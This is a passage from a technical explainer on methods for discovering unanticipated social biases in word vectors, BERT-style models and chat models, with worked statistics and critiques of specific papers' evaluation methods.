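For "tortilla", X − μ is (0.5, −0.5) and A − T is (0.30, −0.38), so their dot product is 0.15 + 0.19 = 0.34. The algorithm therefore links "tortilla" with the first group and "bagel" with the second.

A score of 0.34 means little on its own, because the algorithm picks the highest-scoring words, and some word always scores highest, even by chance. The rotation test accounts for this by randomly rotating all the name vectors together, leaving the word vectors in place, and selecting the best words again. Each rotation preserves the distances among names and among words, and destroys only the relation between names and words. The p-value is the share of rotations that produce a score at least as high as the real one.

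In the example, a quarter turn moves the two groups to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). All four words are then nearest to the first group, and its best score is only 0.04. But a half turn gives 0.34 again, so a good match easily happens by accident in two dimensions. An accidental match is much less likely in the 300 dimensions of real word vectors, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

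Twelve groups and 64 topics give up to 768 p-values, of which about 38 would fall below 0.05 by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / 768. It accepts every result up to the last one that meets its limit, and on average no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false. The stricter Bonferroni correction would require each p-value to be below 0.05 / 768, or about 0.000065. With 10,000 rotations the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so no result could have passed.

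### What the names revealed

Swinger and colleagues used first names from US Social Security records and three public sets of vectors: word2vec, trained on Google News, and fastText and GloVe, both trained on web text. They had statistics on the sex, birth year and race of people with each name, but used them only afterwards, to describe the groups. These are five of the 12 groups in the Google News vectors:

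| Typical names | Who has them | Some words the algorithm linked with them |
|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 98% female, average birth year 1968 | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 78% female, average birth year 1993 | sophomore, junior, freshman |
| Miguel, Deisy, Violeta | 70% Hispanic | illegal immigrant, drug trafficking, deported |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon | 95% male, 32% Black | aggravated robbery, aggravated assault, felonious assault |
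| Yael, Moses, Michal | Israeli names | kosher, hummus, bagel |

Nobody had asked the algorithm for groups that differ by sex, age or race. An American auditor might not have listed the smallest group, which consists of 125 Israeli names. The data did not include religion, but the algorithm linked the words "rabbis", "mosques" and "rosary" with different groups.

The groups are demographically mixed, so labels for them are only approximate. The group linked with violent crime contains many names common among Black men, but 59% of the people with those names are White. The association between "kosher" and Israeli names largely reflects a fact about food, while the one between "illegal immigrant" and Hispanic names could harm applicants with those names if a tool used it to rank them for jobs.

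Swinger and colleagues tested whether people recognised the associations by showing US crowd workers the word triples from the 12 highest-scoring topics. The workers matched each triple to a name group, choosing from about eight on average. The researchers told them to answer based on society's stereotypes, not their own beliefs. The study also collected ratings of how offensive the associations were.

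| Vectors | Significant associations | Workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

Overall, the workers chose the same group as the algorithm 65% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing among eight groups. This is good evidence that many of the associations are real stereotypes. However, only 37% of candidates passed the entrance test on names, and those who passed earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority.

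A mismatch is harder to interpret. The association may be meaningless, or it may be a bias that the workers had never heard of, which is what a search for unlisted biases should find. Statistical significance does not settle which it is. In the GloVe row, more than half of the 768 possible associations were significant, yet the workers recognised a smaller share of them than in any other row. The rotation test can show that names and words are associated more closely than chance would explain, but not that the association means anything to people.

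Swinger and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a version of the Google News vectors that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered in 2016 to remove gender bias. The names still separated partly by gender, but the two most male groups no longer had any significant associations, so the alteration had reduced gender bias. It had not removed racial bias. The algorithm now put names such as Shaneka, Dondre and Tanesha in a group that was 49% female and 49% Black, and linked that group with the same three violent crimes as before.

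Deleting names from the data would not solve the problem. In the original vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A tool that uses an applicant's sport could therefore favour one job over another even with names removed. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 combinations of this kind, and 99% showed the same pattern. This is partly a result of the method, since the algorithm had selected all of these words for pointing in the same direction as the names.

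Finding little or no bias this way seems too weak a reason to approve a set of vectors, though the researchers suggest it could be a "green light". Clustering first names produced no largely Asian American group, even when they asked for more groups, though clustering surnames did. First names also reveal almost nothing about whether a person is disabled or gay, so a clean result would leave biases against many people untested.

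### Screening with lists of good and bad words

First names are also of little use for studying bias about politics or looks. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, studied these biases by choosing the groups in advance and then checking which ones the vectors associate with positive or negative words.

Rozado first checked which biases others had studied, and in April 2019 found 28 papers on bias in word vectors. Of these, 26 mentioned gender and 15 mentioned race or ethnicity. Only about 10% mentioned biases based on traits such as age or religion, and none mentioned political or sexual orientation. Of the papers on gender, 19 described bias against women and none considered bias against men.

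For each comparison, Rozado built an axis by subtracting the combined vector of one group's words (such as "man" and "male") from the combined vector of another's ("woman" and "female"). Rozado then measured where 3,623 words from the Harvard General Inquirer, a dictionary in which people have labelled words as positive or negative, lay along this axis. If the positive words lie mostly towards one group's end, the vectors associate that group with good things. Rozado repeated this on seven sets of vectors.

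Most of the sets associated names popular among African Americans with negative words, as earlier studies had found. Most also associated negative words with old people, the working and middle classes, plain looks, Muslims and conservatives. On gender, positive words tended to lie towards the female end in every set but one.

These results don't depend much on the exact words. Dropping a quarter of the words that defined an axis made almost no difference, and 16 other lists of positive and negative words gave similar results overall. One of these, WEAT's list of 50 words, shows the risk of using a short list. According to Rozado, it showed no difference between men and women, and it suggested a bias against religious believers, while most other lists suggested a mild one against non-believers. A long list may also miss a bias. The 3,623-word list showed no substantial bias against common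 nouns for African Americans, but many of the other lists showed a slight, consistent one.

Rozado's results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that concerns about bias against women in word vectors are "perhaps overstated". Vectors can associate women with kindness and men with engineering at the same time, and for a tool that screens engineers' résumés, the second association matters more. Part of Rozado's reply is that men are also closer to "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer". But an average over thousands of good and bad words can't show whether associating men with engineering would put women at a disadvantage.

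"Negative" words also include both words that may evoke sympathy, such as "sufferer", and words that describe a fault, such as "uncompassionate". To separate the two kinds, Rozado compared the political axis with 3,872 pairs of opposites and found that the words nearest to conservatives, such as "intolerant" and "uneducated", described bad character.

Rozado suggests two possible reasons why nobody had reported this. Researchers may simply have followed the first papers, or the liberal leanings of universities may affect which biases researchers look for. Rozado concedes that the second reason does not explain the neglect of religious minorities.

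### Words linked with two identities at once

Guo and Caliskan, who created CEAT, also developed two methods for finding words associated with an intersectional group in GloVe's static vectors. To find words associated with Black women, the first method measures how much closer a word is to Black women's names than to the names of each other group defined by race and gender. It keeps the word if any of these differences exceeds a threshold. The second method is meant to find "emergent" biases, which are specific to the combination of race and gender. It takes the words from the first method and removes those associated with women or African Americans in general. "Hair weaves" should remain, for example.

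They tested both methods on the same 98 words. Some were stereotypes that people had written down in an earlier survey about six groups, and the rest were unrelated words. The last column below gives the accuracy of a program that answers "no" to every word, and is not in their paper.

| Task | Words to find | Accuracy | Chance rate they report | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, intersectional | 14 | 81.6% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
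| Mexican American women, intersectional | 13 | 82.7% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Black women, emergent | 9 | 84.7% | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| Mexican American women, emergent | 6 | 65.3% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

Accuracy and the chance rate are not comparable, so the large gap between them is misleading. The chance rate is the share of the 98 words that the method should find (14 of 98 is 14.3%), whereas accuracy also counts the words it correctly leaves out. A program that always answered "no" would find nothing and still be more accurate than the method on all four tasks.

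In the last row, an accuracy of 65.3% means 34 mistakes in 98 words. At most six of these could be misses, so at least 28 were false alarms. Guo and Caliskan also used the same 98 words to choose their thresholds, which makes the results look better than they would on new words. The methods may still rank words usefully. But with this many false alarms, searching GloVe's two million words would produce a very long list, and Guo and Caliskan accept that people would have to check it.

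*WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) left more of the search to the user. Its visual tool draws each word as a line that crosses five scales, for gender, race, religion, age and wealth. A word's position on a scale depends on how much closer its vector is to one group than to the other. The user marks the ends of several scales, and the tool lists the words that lie near all of them. In the Google News vectors, the words near Black, Muslim and male included "gun", "assassination" and "thugs", while those near young, Christian and male included "career" and "brilliant".

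The examples are disturbing, but the tool has no equivalent of the rotation test. Ghai and colleagues' examples are words that rank, for each of the groups, in the top quarter of words on that group's side of the scale. If the scales are unrelated and half of all words fall on each side, one word in eight meets this condition for one group, and one in 512 meets it for three. About 98 of the 50,000 words they loaded would meet it by chance for any combination of three groups. A user reading those words is likely to notice the ones that fit a stereotype.

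The tool also misses emergent biases because it lists only words that lie near each group separately. Each scale has only two ends, so the tool counts the word "asian" as White.

### What a person still has to supply

| Search | What a person supplies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Swinger and colleagues | A list of names and the number of groups | Groups of names, and words linked with each |
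| Rozado | Groups, words that define them, and a list of good and bad words | Which group is nearer to the good words |
| Guo and Caliskan | Names sorted by race and gender, candidate words and a threshold | Words linked with a combination of groups |
| Ghai and colleagues | Pairs of groups and words that define them | Words near any combination the user selects |

Only Swinger and colleagues' algorithm finds the groups itself, and the list of names limits which groups it can find. It could detect caste bias, for example, only if the list included Indian surnames. In every case, a person also has to read the results and decide which matter.

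### From static vectors to BERT

All of these searches need one vector per word, but BERT's vector for a word changes with its context. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that BERT's vectors for the same word differ most in the upper layers. In every layer of BERT and similar models, the vectors also favour some directions, so two unrelated words can have a fairly high cosine similarity, and small differences in similarity are harder to interpret.

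The simplest workaround is to search static word vectors for biases and then test for those biases in BERT. Guo and Caliskan did this with words for emergent biases about Mexican American women, and CEAT gave an effect size of 0.86 with random sentences and 0.58 with fixed ones. But this method can't find a bias that exists only in BERT.

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, instead turned BERT's vectors into static ones. They collected many sentences containing a word, averaged the vectors of its pieces in each sentence, then averaged over the sentences. The vectors built from one fixed layer of the larger BERT and 500,000 sentences matched human judgements of word similarity better than word2vec and GloVe on all four datasets.

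An auditor could run Swinger and colleagues' algorithm on such vectors without changing it, but choosing the layer is difficult. Bommasani and colleagues measured gender, racial and religious bias in every layer of nine models and found that the amount varied widely between layers. Different measures of the same bias also gave conflicting results about which layers had more of it. Averaging over sentences also hides any bias that appears only in certain contexts.

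Names also cause problems. BERT's tokeniser splits many of the rarer ones into several tokens, and Lepori found that BERT's vectors for Black women's names were poor indicators of gender. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) reports a related effect in fairly small language models: a string gets significantly more probability when it is a single token than when the tokeniser splits it. A search could therefore separate common names from rare ones, and auditors could mistake the result for a racial bias.

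An, Li and colleagues (2022) had more success with names in *SODAPOP*. They averaged BERT's vectors for each of 622 names across 1,000 contexts, and the names tended to cluster by both gender and race. A simple classifier trained on two thirds of the names predicted the gender of the rest with 86% accuracy. Averaging the vectors and choosing names that strongly indicate race probably both helped. Some of the separation could still reflect how the tokeniser splits the names.

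In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's vectors for individual occurrences of words, so they needed no list of names. Their method uses about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they kept only about 210,000 occurrences from 250,000 news sentences. They sorted these into 1,000 clusters. Three people examined 279 of the clusters from the final layer and found 243 (87.1%) meaningful.

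One cluster combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline unrelated to women, which praised welfare staff for the "good housekeeping" that uncovered an error in disability payments. Another cluster grouped names by region of origin, which Dalvi and colleagues say should play no part in a loan decision.

These biases are fully unlisted, since nobody had supplied a group or an attribute. But they are a small part of the output. Thirty per cent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, so an auditor has to read through many clusters about grammar or capitalization to find them. Dalvi and colleagues also had no test like the random rotations to show which groupings were stronger than chance.

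*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same clustering to explain the decisions of trained classifiers. The word "trump" falls into several clusters, each reflecting a different use. The paper also clusters the vectors that represent whole texts. An engineer could try clustering whole texts with a sentiment tool like Bohannon's, to see whether those that mention Trump group together regardless of their other content.

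Names could distort such a search. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that most of the text-embedding models it tested rated two stories with opposite meanings and the same character name as more similar than two versions of the same story with different names. Texts could therefore cluster by name instead of content. Few checklists would include this sensitivity to names, which is itself a bias.

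An and colleagues avoided many of these difficulties by clustering names according to what a finished model does with them. They fine-tuned BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations, and then searched for biases as follows:

1. Take a situation, ask "How would you describe" the person in it, and insert a name.
2. Have RoBERTa produce many wrong answers by replacing up to three tokens of the right one.
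3. For each name and each word, calculate how often a wrong answer containing the word fools the model.
4. Compare these rates between groups of names.

With 220 names and 50 situations, this produced 19.2 million questions and a success rate for each of 443 words. The auditor has to supply names sorted by race and gender, but not the stereotypes. Wrong answers containing "violent" or "dead" were more likely to fool the model when the person had a Black woman's name, and wrong answers containing "outgoing" or "funny" were more likely to fool it when she had a White woman's name. The differences were small, around 4% of the average success rate, but most were very unlikely to be due to chance. In one situation selected for closer study, they reached about 7%, with "vicious" and "brutal" more successful for Black women's names and "educated" and "caring" for White women's names.

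When An and colleagues clustered the names by their success rates, k-means separated White women's names from Black women's with 90% accuracy, where 50% would mean no difference. After they applied a method for removing racial bias from the model, that accuracy was still 90%, and the accuracy of separating Black women's names from Black men's had risen from 58% to 86%. Reducing one bias may make another easier to see. Similarly, in Swinger and colleagues' search, Black women's and men's names were grouped together once the vectors contained less information about gender.

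## Finding biases in the text a model writes

In An and colleagues' search, one model supplied the words and another evaluated them. An auditor can also take the words directly from the model being tested. The auditor chooses the groups to compare but doesn't have to name any stereotypes in advance. The auditor gives the model the same unfinished text about each group, and the model adds words to which it assigns a high probability. Software then looks for words that appear more often for one group than for the others.

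The methods differ in how much text the model writes, from a single word in a gap to a ten-sentence story, and in how they decide that a word belongs to a group. The way they assign words to groups can create findings that the text doesn't support.

### One word in a gap

Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, wrote 15 templates such as "The woman dreams of being a ____" and filled them with 28 terms for people, half female and half male. This gave 420 sentences in each of six languages. For each sentence they took the K words that a model rated most probable and looked them up in HurtLex, a multilingual dictionary of offensive words:

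HONEST score = hurtful completions / (number of sentences × K)

With K set to 1, the smaller BERT scored 1.19% (5 of 420 sentences), and one version of CamemBERT, a French model of the same type, scored 18.57% (78 sentences).

The kind of insult depended on gender. In English, words from the dictionary's prostitution category made up 5.5% of completions for female terms and 1.1% for male ones, while general insults were more common for men (6.4% against 2.8%). The size of these percentages is doubtful because they conflict with the paper's overall scores. The same table reports that 7.4% of women's completions were animal words. Combined with the 6.4% for men, this implies that at least 6.9% of all completions were hurtful, but no English BERT-style model in the paper has an overall score that high. The two sets of figures must have been calculated differently, so the contrast between men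 and women is more useful than the percentages themselves. *FairBelief* (2024) later ran the test on several families of text-generating models and also found more hurtful completions for female terms.

HONEST lets the model complete a sentence with any word, but counts only the words in a dictionary of hurtful terms. It can therefore find insults that nobody predicted for a particular group, but not stereotypes made of ordinary words, such as "The woman dreams of being a nurse." Nozza and colleagues point out that the Italian dictionary lists many insults only in their masculine form, and that it counts "he is gay" as hurtful even though the sentence may not be.

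Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, did without a dictionary. They gave BERT, RoBERTa and other models questions such as "Why are parents so ____?" and took the 200 most probable words. They then ranked each word by

ln [P(word | "Why are parents so ____?") / P(word | "Why are ____ so ____?")]

This is Kurita's correction with the roles reversed, so "strict" ranks high only if mentioning parents makes it more likely.

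RoBERTa's words for Greece included "failing" and "crumbling", and its words for liberals included "phony" and "rabid". These words are so unpleasant partly because the question asked why a group is "so" something, and people who ask that are often complaining. A difference between the words for two groups is better evidence of bias than the words for either group alone.

Choenni and colleagues also trained the models further on 4,354 articles from each of five American news outlets. RoBERTa's words for police officers included "cold" and "deadly" after training on the New Yorker's articles, and "polite" and "loyal" after training on Fox News's. Such shifts were already visible with about 1,000 articles. The examples are hand-picked, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions about the outlets from them. But if so little text can change the associations, the biases found in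 the public version of BERT may not match those in a version that a company has trained further.

### Forcing the first letter

A model's most probable words tend to be familiar stereotypes. To find less familiar associations, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (*BiasDora*, 2024) specified the first letter of the answer. They took about 400 descriptions of people from CrowS-Pairs and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 to complete phrases such as "This pierced person is a t____", ten times for every letter of the alphabet. They also tested models that produce or describe images.

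To find the words specific to a description, they used tf-idf, a standard measure from search engines. It multiplies how often a word occurs with a description by a factor that shrinks as the word occurs with more of the other descriptions. They then tested the remaining pairs of words and descriptions for significance, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

Some of the results are associations that few auditors would have listed, such as Italians with "kidnapper" and landlords with "tyrant". They are hard to interpret because the model had to start its word with a given letter. English has few nouns for people that begin with k, so "kidnapper" may be what is left when the model can't use a more natural word. The result doesn't show what GPT-4o would write about an Italian in a letter of reference. Many of the descriptions given to the model are also already insults, so an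 association such as "ugly person" with "repulsive" is close to a definition.

Raj and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa trained to detect toxic language to pick out the worst associations. For text, they gave it the whole sentence, including the group's name. That name could raise the toxicity score by itself, as some countries' names seemed to do in Ahn and Oh's classifier. GPT-4o also rated how biased each association was, and agreed with human annotators on about 74% of a sample of 500.

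### Comparing self-descriptions

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for longer texts, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They collected 90 descriptions of each of the 15 combinations from each model, 2,700 in total.

The name comes from linguistics, where a category is "marked" if people usually mention it and "unmarked" if they take it for granted, as American texts often do with whiteness. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared each group with White people, men or both. A word counts as typical of Black women only if it is significantly more common in descriptions of them than in descriptions of White people and than in descriptions of men.

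Simply dividing one frequency by another would fill the list with rare words, because a word that occurs three times for one group and never for the other has an infinite ratio. Their statistic avoids this by adding the word's count in the rest of the collection, α, to both sides. If a and b are the word's counts in the two sets of texts, then

z = (difference in log odds after adding α) / √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α))

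Suppose each set of texts has 10,000 words, and so does the rest of the collection. "Resilience" occurs 30 times in the texts about Black women, 5 times in those about White people and 10 times in the rest. Adding the counts from the rest to each set gives odds of 40 to 19,960 and 15 to 19,985. The difference in their logarithms is 0.98. Dividing it by its standard error, 0.30, gives a z of 3.2, which is above the threshold of 1.96. A word with counts of 3, 0 and 1 has a larger difference in log odds (1.39), but its z is only 1.2, below the threshold, because so few occurrences make the estimate uncertain.

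Cheng and colleagues applied the usual threshold for a single test to every word. With 4,000 words, up to about 100 could pass one comparison by chance. The words at the top of their lists are less likely to be there by chance. After the researchers removed pronouns and direct references to race and gender, a classifier could still identify which group a GPT-4 description was about with 96% accuracy, and it relied on many of the same words.

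Those words included "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, "curvaceous" and "vibrant" for Latina women, and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. None of the top words was negative, so a dictionary of insults would have found nothing. Counting words from a dictionary of racial stereotypes was misleading, because GPT-3.5 called so many White characters "tall" and "athletic" that they appeared to fit stereotypes of Black people better than its Black characters did.

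Flattering words can still do harm, for example if they lead people to expect Black women to endure hardship without help. Some of these words may even be a side effect of attempts to remove bias. GPT-3.5 used "independent" distinctively for women, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model mentions this trait only when describing people who are stereotyped as lacking it.

These texts probably contain more remarks about race than a model would write unprompted, because the prompts name a race and ask for a self-description. But the pattern also appeared in short stories, where "martial arts" was typical of Asian characters.

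### From stories to concepts

*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026) is the most ambitious search for biases in stories written by models. Two versions of Llama 3.2 and one of Qwen3 wrote stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in one of 87 places, such as a courthouse or a climbing gym. For each experimental condition with two characters, a model wrote 8,700 stories for gender and 10,440 each for race and religion.

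They compared phrases instead of single words, which takes more preparation:

1. **Extract.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, lists the main characteristics of each character and then checks its list against the story.
2. **Split.** It divides compound phrases, so that a character who "engages in conversation casually and appears laid-back" becomes "conversational" and "laid-back".
3. **Merge.** An encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and software merges phrases whose cosine similarity reaches 0.63, such as "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter".
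4. **Select.** Within each of ten types of location, such as healthcare or sports, a concept counts as typical of a group if it has a positive distinctiveness score and a chi-squared test gives p below 0.05.
5. **Remove definitions.** Qwen3-32B deletes concepts that could never apply to another group, such as "female" for women.

Pan and colleagues checked the first three steps by hand on 50 stories. The extraction found 98.6% of the relevant concepts, and 93.3% of what it extracted was correct. The splitting was right 97.1% of the time. The merging never combined phrases with different meanings (homogeneity of 1), but it left some phrases with the same meaning apart (completeness of 0.89). The last step was right for 98% of a sample of 100 concepts. These are good results for the handling of phrases, but they don't show whether a phrase that passes step 4 is typical of the group.

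The search produced several hundred associations for most groups. In the smaller Llama's two-character stories, women were "nervous" in legal settings and men were "supportive" in economic ones. With prompts for negative experiences, Asian characters "struggled to communicate". Qwen3's Asian characters were "quiet" in schools and "silent" in hospitals. Pan and colleagues highlight "entrepreneur" for Black characters and "medical professional" for Asian characters as associations beyond the stereotypes people usually anticipate.

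The results on religion are less interesting. Buddhist characters meditate and Christian characters are "devout" in nearly every setting. Such concepts mostly repeat what the prompt said about the character, but step 5 leaves them in because they could also apply to other groups. A Muslim can also meditate, for example.

The stories also use only two characters for each race, so every Black character is either "Lamar, black race" or "Zuri, black race". An association with Black people could be an association with one of these names, and auditors can't tell which by generating more stories about the same two characters.

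### What the distinctiveness score measures

The score for a concept and a group A is

S = (n_A − min n_B) / N_A

Here n_A is the number of texts about A that contain the concept, N_A is the number of texts about A, and min n_B is the smallest count among the other groups. Pan and colleagues write that a high score means the concept is much more frequent for A than for any other group. The formula doesn't do this, as an invented case with 100 texts per group shows:

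| Group | Texts with the concept | S | S if we subtract the largest rival count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| B | 28 | 0.23 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A and B differ by only two texts in 100, which could easily be chance. Yet both get high scores, because the formula compares each of them with C. The chi-squared test doesn't catch this, because it tests whether the three counts could come from one common rate, and they clearly could not (p is about 0.00001). The concept passes both checks and is listed twice, as a bias about A and as a bias about B, when the real difference is that the model rarely uses it for C.

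This affects the paper's main examples. In the list of highest-scoring associations, "entrepreneur" appears for both Black and Middle Eastern characters, and "medical professional" for both Asian and Middle Eastern characters. The model may seldom make White characters entrepreneurs, rather than specially link Black people with business, but we can't determine which from the printed scores. "Nervous" in healthcare likewise appears for both White and Asian characters. The gender results don't have this problem because, with two groups, there is only one rival count.

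### How many associations could be chance

Pan and colleagues test every concept in every type of location at the 5% level. They don't correct for the number of tests, although Swinger and colleagues did so for word vectors. We can't calculate the expected number of false alarms without knowing how many concepts they tested, but they report the average p-value of the associations they kept, which gives a rough limit on the share due to chance. Chance results that pass a threshold of 0.05 have p-values spread about evenly between 0 and 0.05, so they average 0.025, while real associations have lower p-values. If the average for a group is 0.0125, chance can account for at most half of its list.

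These are the figures for the smaller Llama. The last column is not in the paper:

| Stories | Associations per group | Average p-value | Most that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character, gender | 113–169 | 0.020–0.024 | 81–96% |
| One character, race | 333–436 | 0.015–0.019 | 60–74% |
| One character, religion | 777–968 | 0.010–0.011 | 38–43% |
| Two characters, gender | 167–277 | 0.013–0.018 | 53–72% |
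| Two characters, race | 590–684 | 0.016–0.017 | 62–68% |
| Two characters, religion | 678–832 | 0.012 | 46–49% |

The true shares of accidental associations are probably lower, since some real associations have p-values well above zero. But nearly all of the 113 associations for men in the one-character stories could be accidents. The lists for religion are the most reliable, but they are also the ones that mostly repeat the prompt.

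Most of the differences are also tiny. For race in the two-character stories, the average score is about 0.002. Each racial group has about 520 texts in a typical type of location, based on the paper's story counts, so that score is a difference of roughly one text.

The chi-squared test is unreliable for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in three texts about one racial group and in none about the other three groups, the test gives p = 0.03 and the concept passes. It should fail, because three texts scattered at random among four equal groups all land in the same group about 6% of the time. The highest-scoring associations are much less likely to be due to chance, so an auditor would do better to read those than to compare the totals.

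In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to 650,000 stories written by 23 recent models in ten languages. They corrected for multiple tests and kept an association only if the trait was at least twice as common for the group as overall. They would have dropped the association in the invented case, where the concept occurs in 30% of A's texts and 21% of all texts, a ratio of 1.4. They still found 1,580 associations, and British raters judged about 15% of them harmful. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance.

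They achieved this by limiting which biases their software can find. It sorts each character into 79 fixed values of attributes such as income, religion and occupation. Quietness isn't one of them, so the software could never detect that a model makes Asian characters quiet.

### Stories from the model's internal states

Pan and colleagues also tried a variation that uses internal vectors. They took the vectors that the smaller Llama computed at its second layer for the words naming the characters and the place. They then inserted these vectors at the third layer while the model processed another prompt, which asked for a story about "X X X X X X". The inserted vectors were the model's only information about the characters when it wrote the story.

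The number of associations rose from 277 to 332 for women and from 167 to 266 for men. It rose slightly for race and fell by at least half for every religion. Nine of the ten highest-scoring associations on religion linked Christians with "devout" in different settings. Pan and colleagues suggest that the method disrupts the surface cues that normally trigger religious content. The vectors may also carry less of the prompt across. Pan and colleagues describe this work as exploratory. It shows only that early vectors contain enough information about a group to influence a story, and it doesn't locate a bias in the network.

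### What carries over to BERT

BERT-style models fill in missing words rather than write stories, so an auditor can't run Pan and colleagues' search on them unchanged. But the auditor could put the story settings into single sentences, such as "Zhang, an Asian man, was at the hospital and felt ____", then change the name and group and compare the probability of every word in the vocabulary.

This is easier than collecting stories in one respect, because the auditor can read BERT's probabilities directly and needs no large sample to estimate how often "nervous" appears. Raj and colleagues' prompts with a fixed letter are also unnecessary, since the auditor can already see the probabilities of all words beginning with k. The uncertainty comes instead from the choice of sentences and names, so the auditor has to vary both. It also makes sense to compare each group with the average of the others,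 or with each in turn, rather than with the lowest.

The gap in a test sentence holds only one token, so it can be filled with "nervous" but not "struggles to communicate". The wording around the gap also determines what kind of word can fill it, so "felt" brings out emotions and "worked as a" brings out jobs. A story written by the model can reveal differences that the auditor never thought to ask about.

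People still use gap-filling this way. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) collects a model's most probable words for such prompts and uses these words as the starting point for reducing the model's biases. When the model is BERT, the prompts contain a mask.

There is some evidence that words from a BERT-style model can lead auditors to recognisable stereotypes. An and colleagues used RoBERTa to generate wrong answers by filling gaps in text, then matched the words that misled their BERT model to 15 traits, such as "wealthy" and "warm". They compared the results for Black and White women's names with a survey of how Americans think society sees Black and White people. The direction of the difference between the two groups matched White respondents' answers on 12 traits and Black respondents' answers on nine, so the model's associations are somewhat closer to the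 stereotypes that White Americans perceive than to those that Black Americans perceive.

None of these methods work on a finished tool such as Bohannon's sentiment classifier, which returns only a label. An auditor has to vary the tool's input instead.

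## Letting a language model propose biases and testing each one

Auditors can vary a finished tool's input without access to the network's vectors or probabilities, but somebody has to decide which details to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose them. Their software reads a few examples of the texts another model must judge, proposes biases, writes the test cases and runs the statistics.

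Arcuschin and colleagues audited seven chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on three yes-or-no decisions: whether to interview someone for a software engineering job (1,336 résumés), whether to approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) and whether to admit a student to a university (1,500 synthetic applications). Chat models like these write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers looked only for biases that did not appear in that reasoning.

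### From 30 examples to a tested bias

The software works in seven steps:

1. **Sort the inputs.** An encoder turns each application into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into ten groups. The software takes three applications from each group, 30 in all.
2. **Propose concepts.** OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 and lists concepts that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal tone. For each concept it describes one edit that strengthens it and one that weakens it.
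3. **Write paired inputs.** A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, produces the two versions of each application.
4. **Drop confounded concepts.** GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per concept. A concept survives if at least 75% of its pairs change little besides the concept.
5. **Drop concepts the audited model openly uses.** If the model gives a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, the software doesn't test it.
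6. **Compare decisions.** The audited model judges both versions of 200 applications, then of more in each later round. The software drops a concept if the model cites it in more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed.
7. **Test the difference**, with a correction for the number of concepts.

In step 2, o3 is not given the audited model's answers, so its proposals are guesses about the task, based on 30 examples and its general knowledge of prejudice. It is asked what a "malicious or biased human" might pick up from the application.

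Step 4 removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. For example, one test replaced an applicant's college with either an Ivy League university or a community college, but this often changed a bachelor's degree into a lower one. Another made applicants look older by adding jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave them more experience. Dropping these tests was right, but it means a bias can go undetected because nobody can isolate it cleanly. Missing age bias would be serious. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that nearly all of the largest American companies use Workday's screening software, and that Workday must face claims in court that it discriminated against older workers, among others.

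### The arithmetic of a paired test

McNemar's test ignores every pair in which the model made the same decision twice. Let b be the number of pairs in which it accepted only the version with the concept, and c the number in which it accepted only the version without it. The statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that 150 of 2,500 decisions flip one way and 75 flip the other way. The effect is (150 − 75) / 2,500, or 3 percentage points, and the statistic is (150 − 75)² / (150 + 75) = 25. If the concept made no difference, each flip would be like a coin toss, and we would expect about 112 in each direction. A count of 150 is five standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 0.0000006.

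The software uses the Bonferroni correction, so with 60 concepts the significance threshold is 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. The p-value in the example is well below this.

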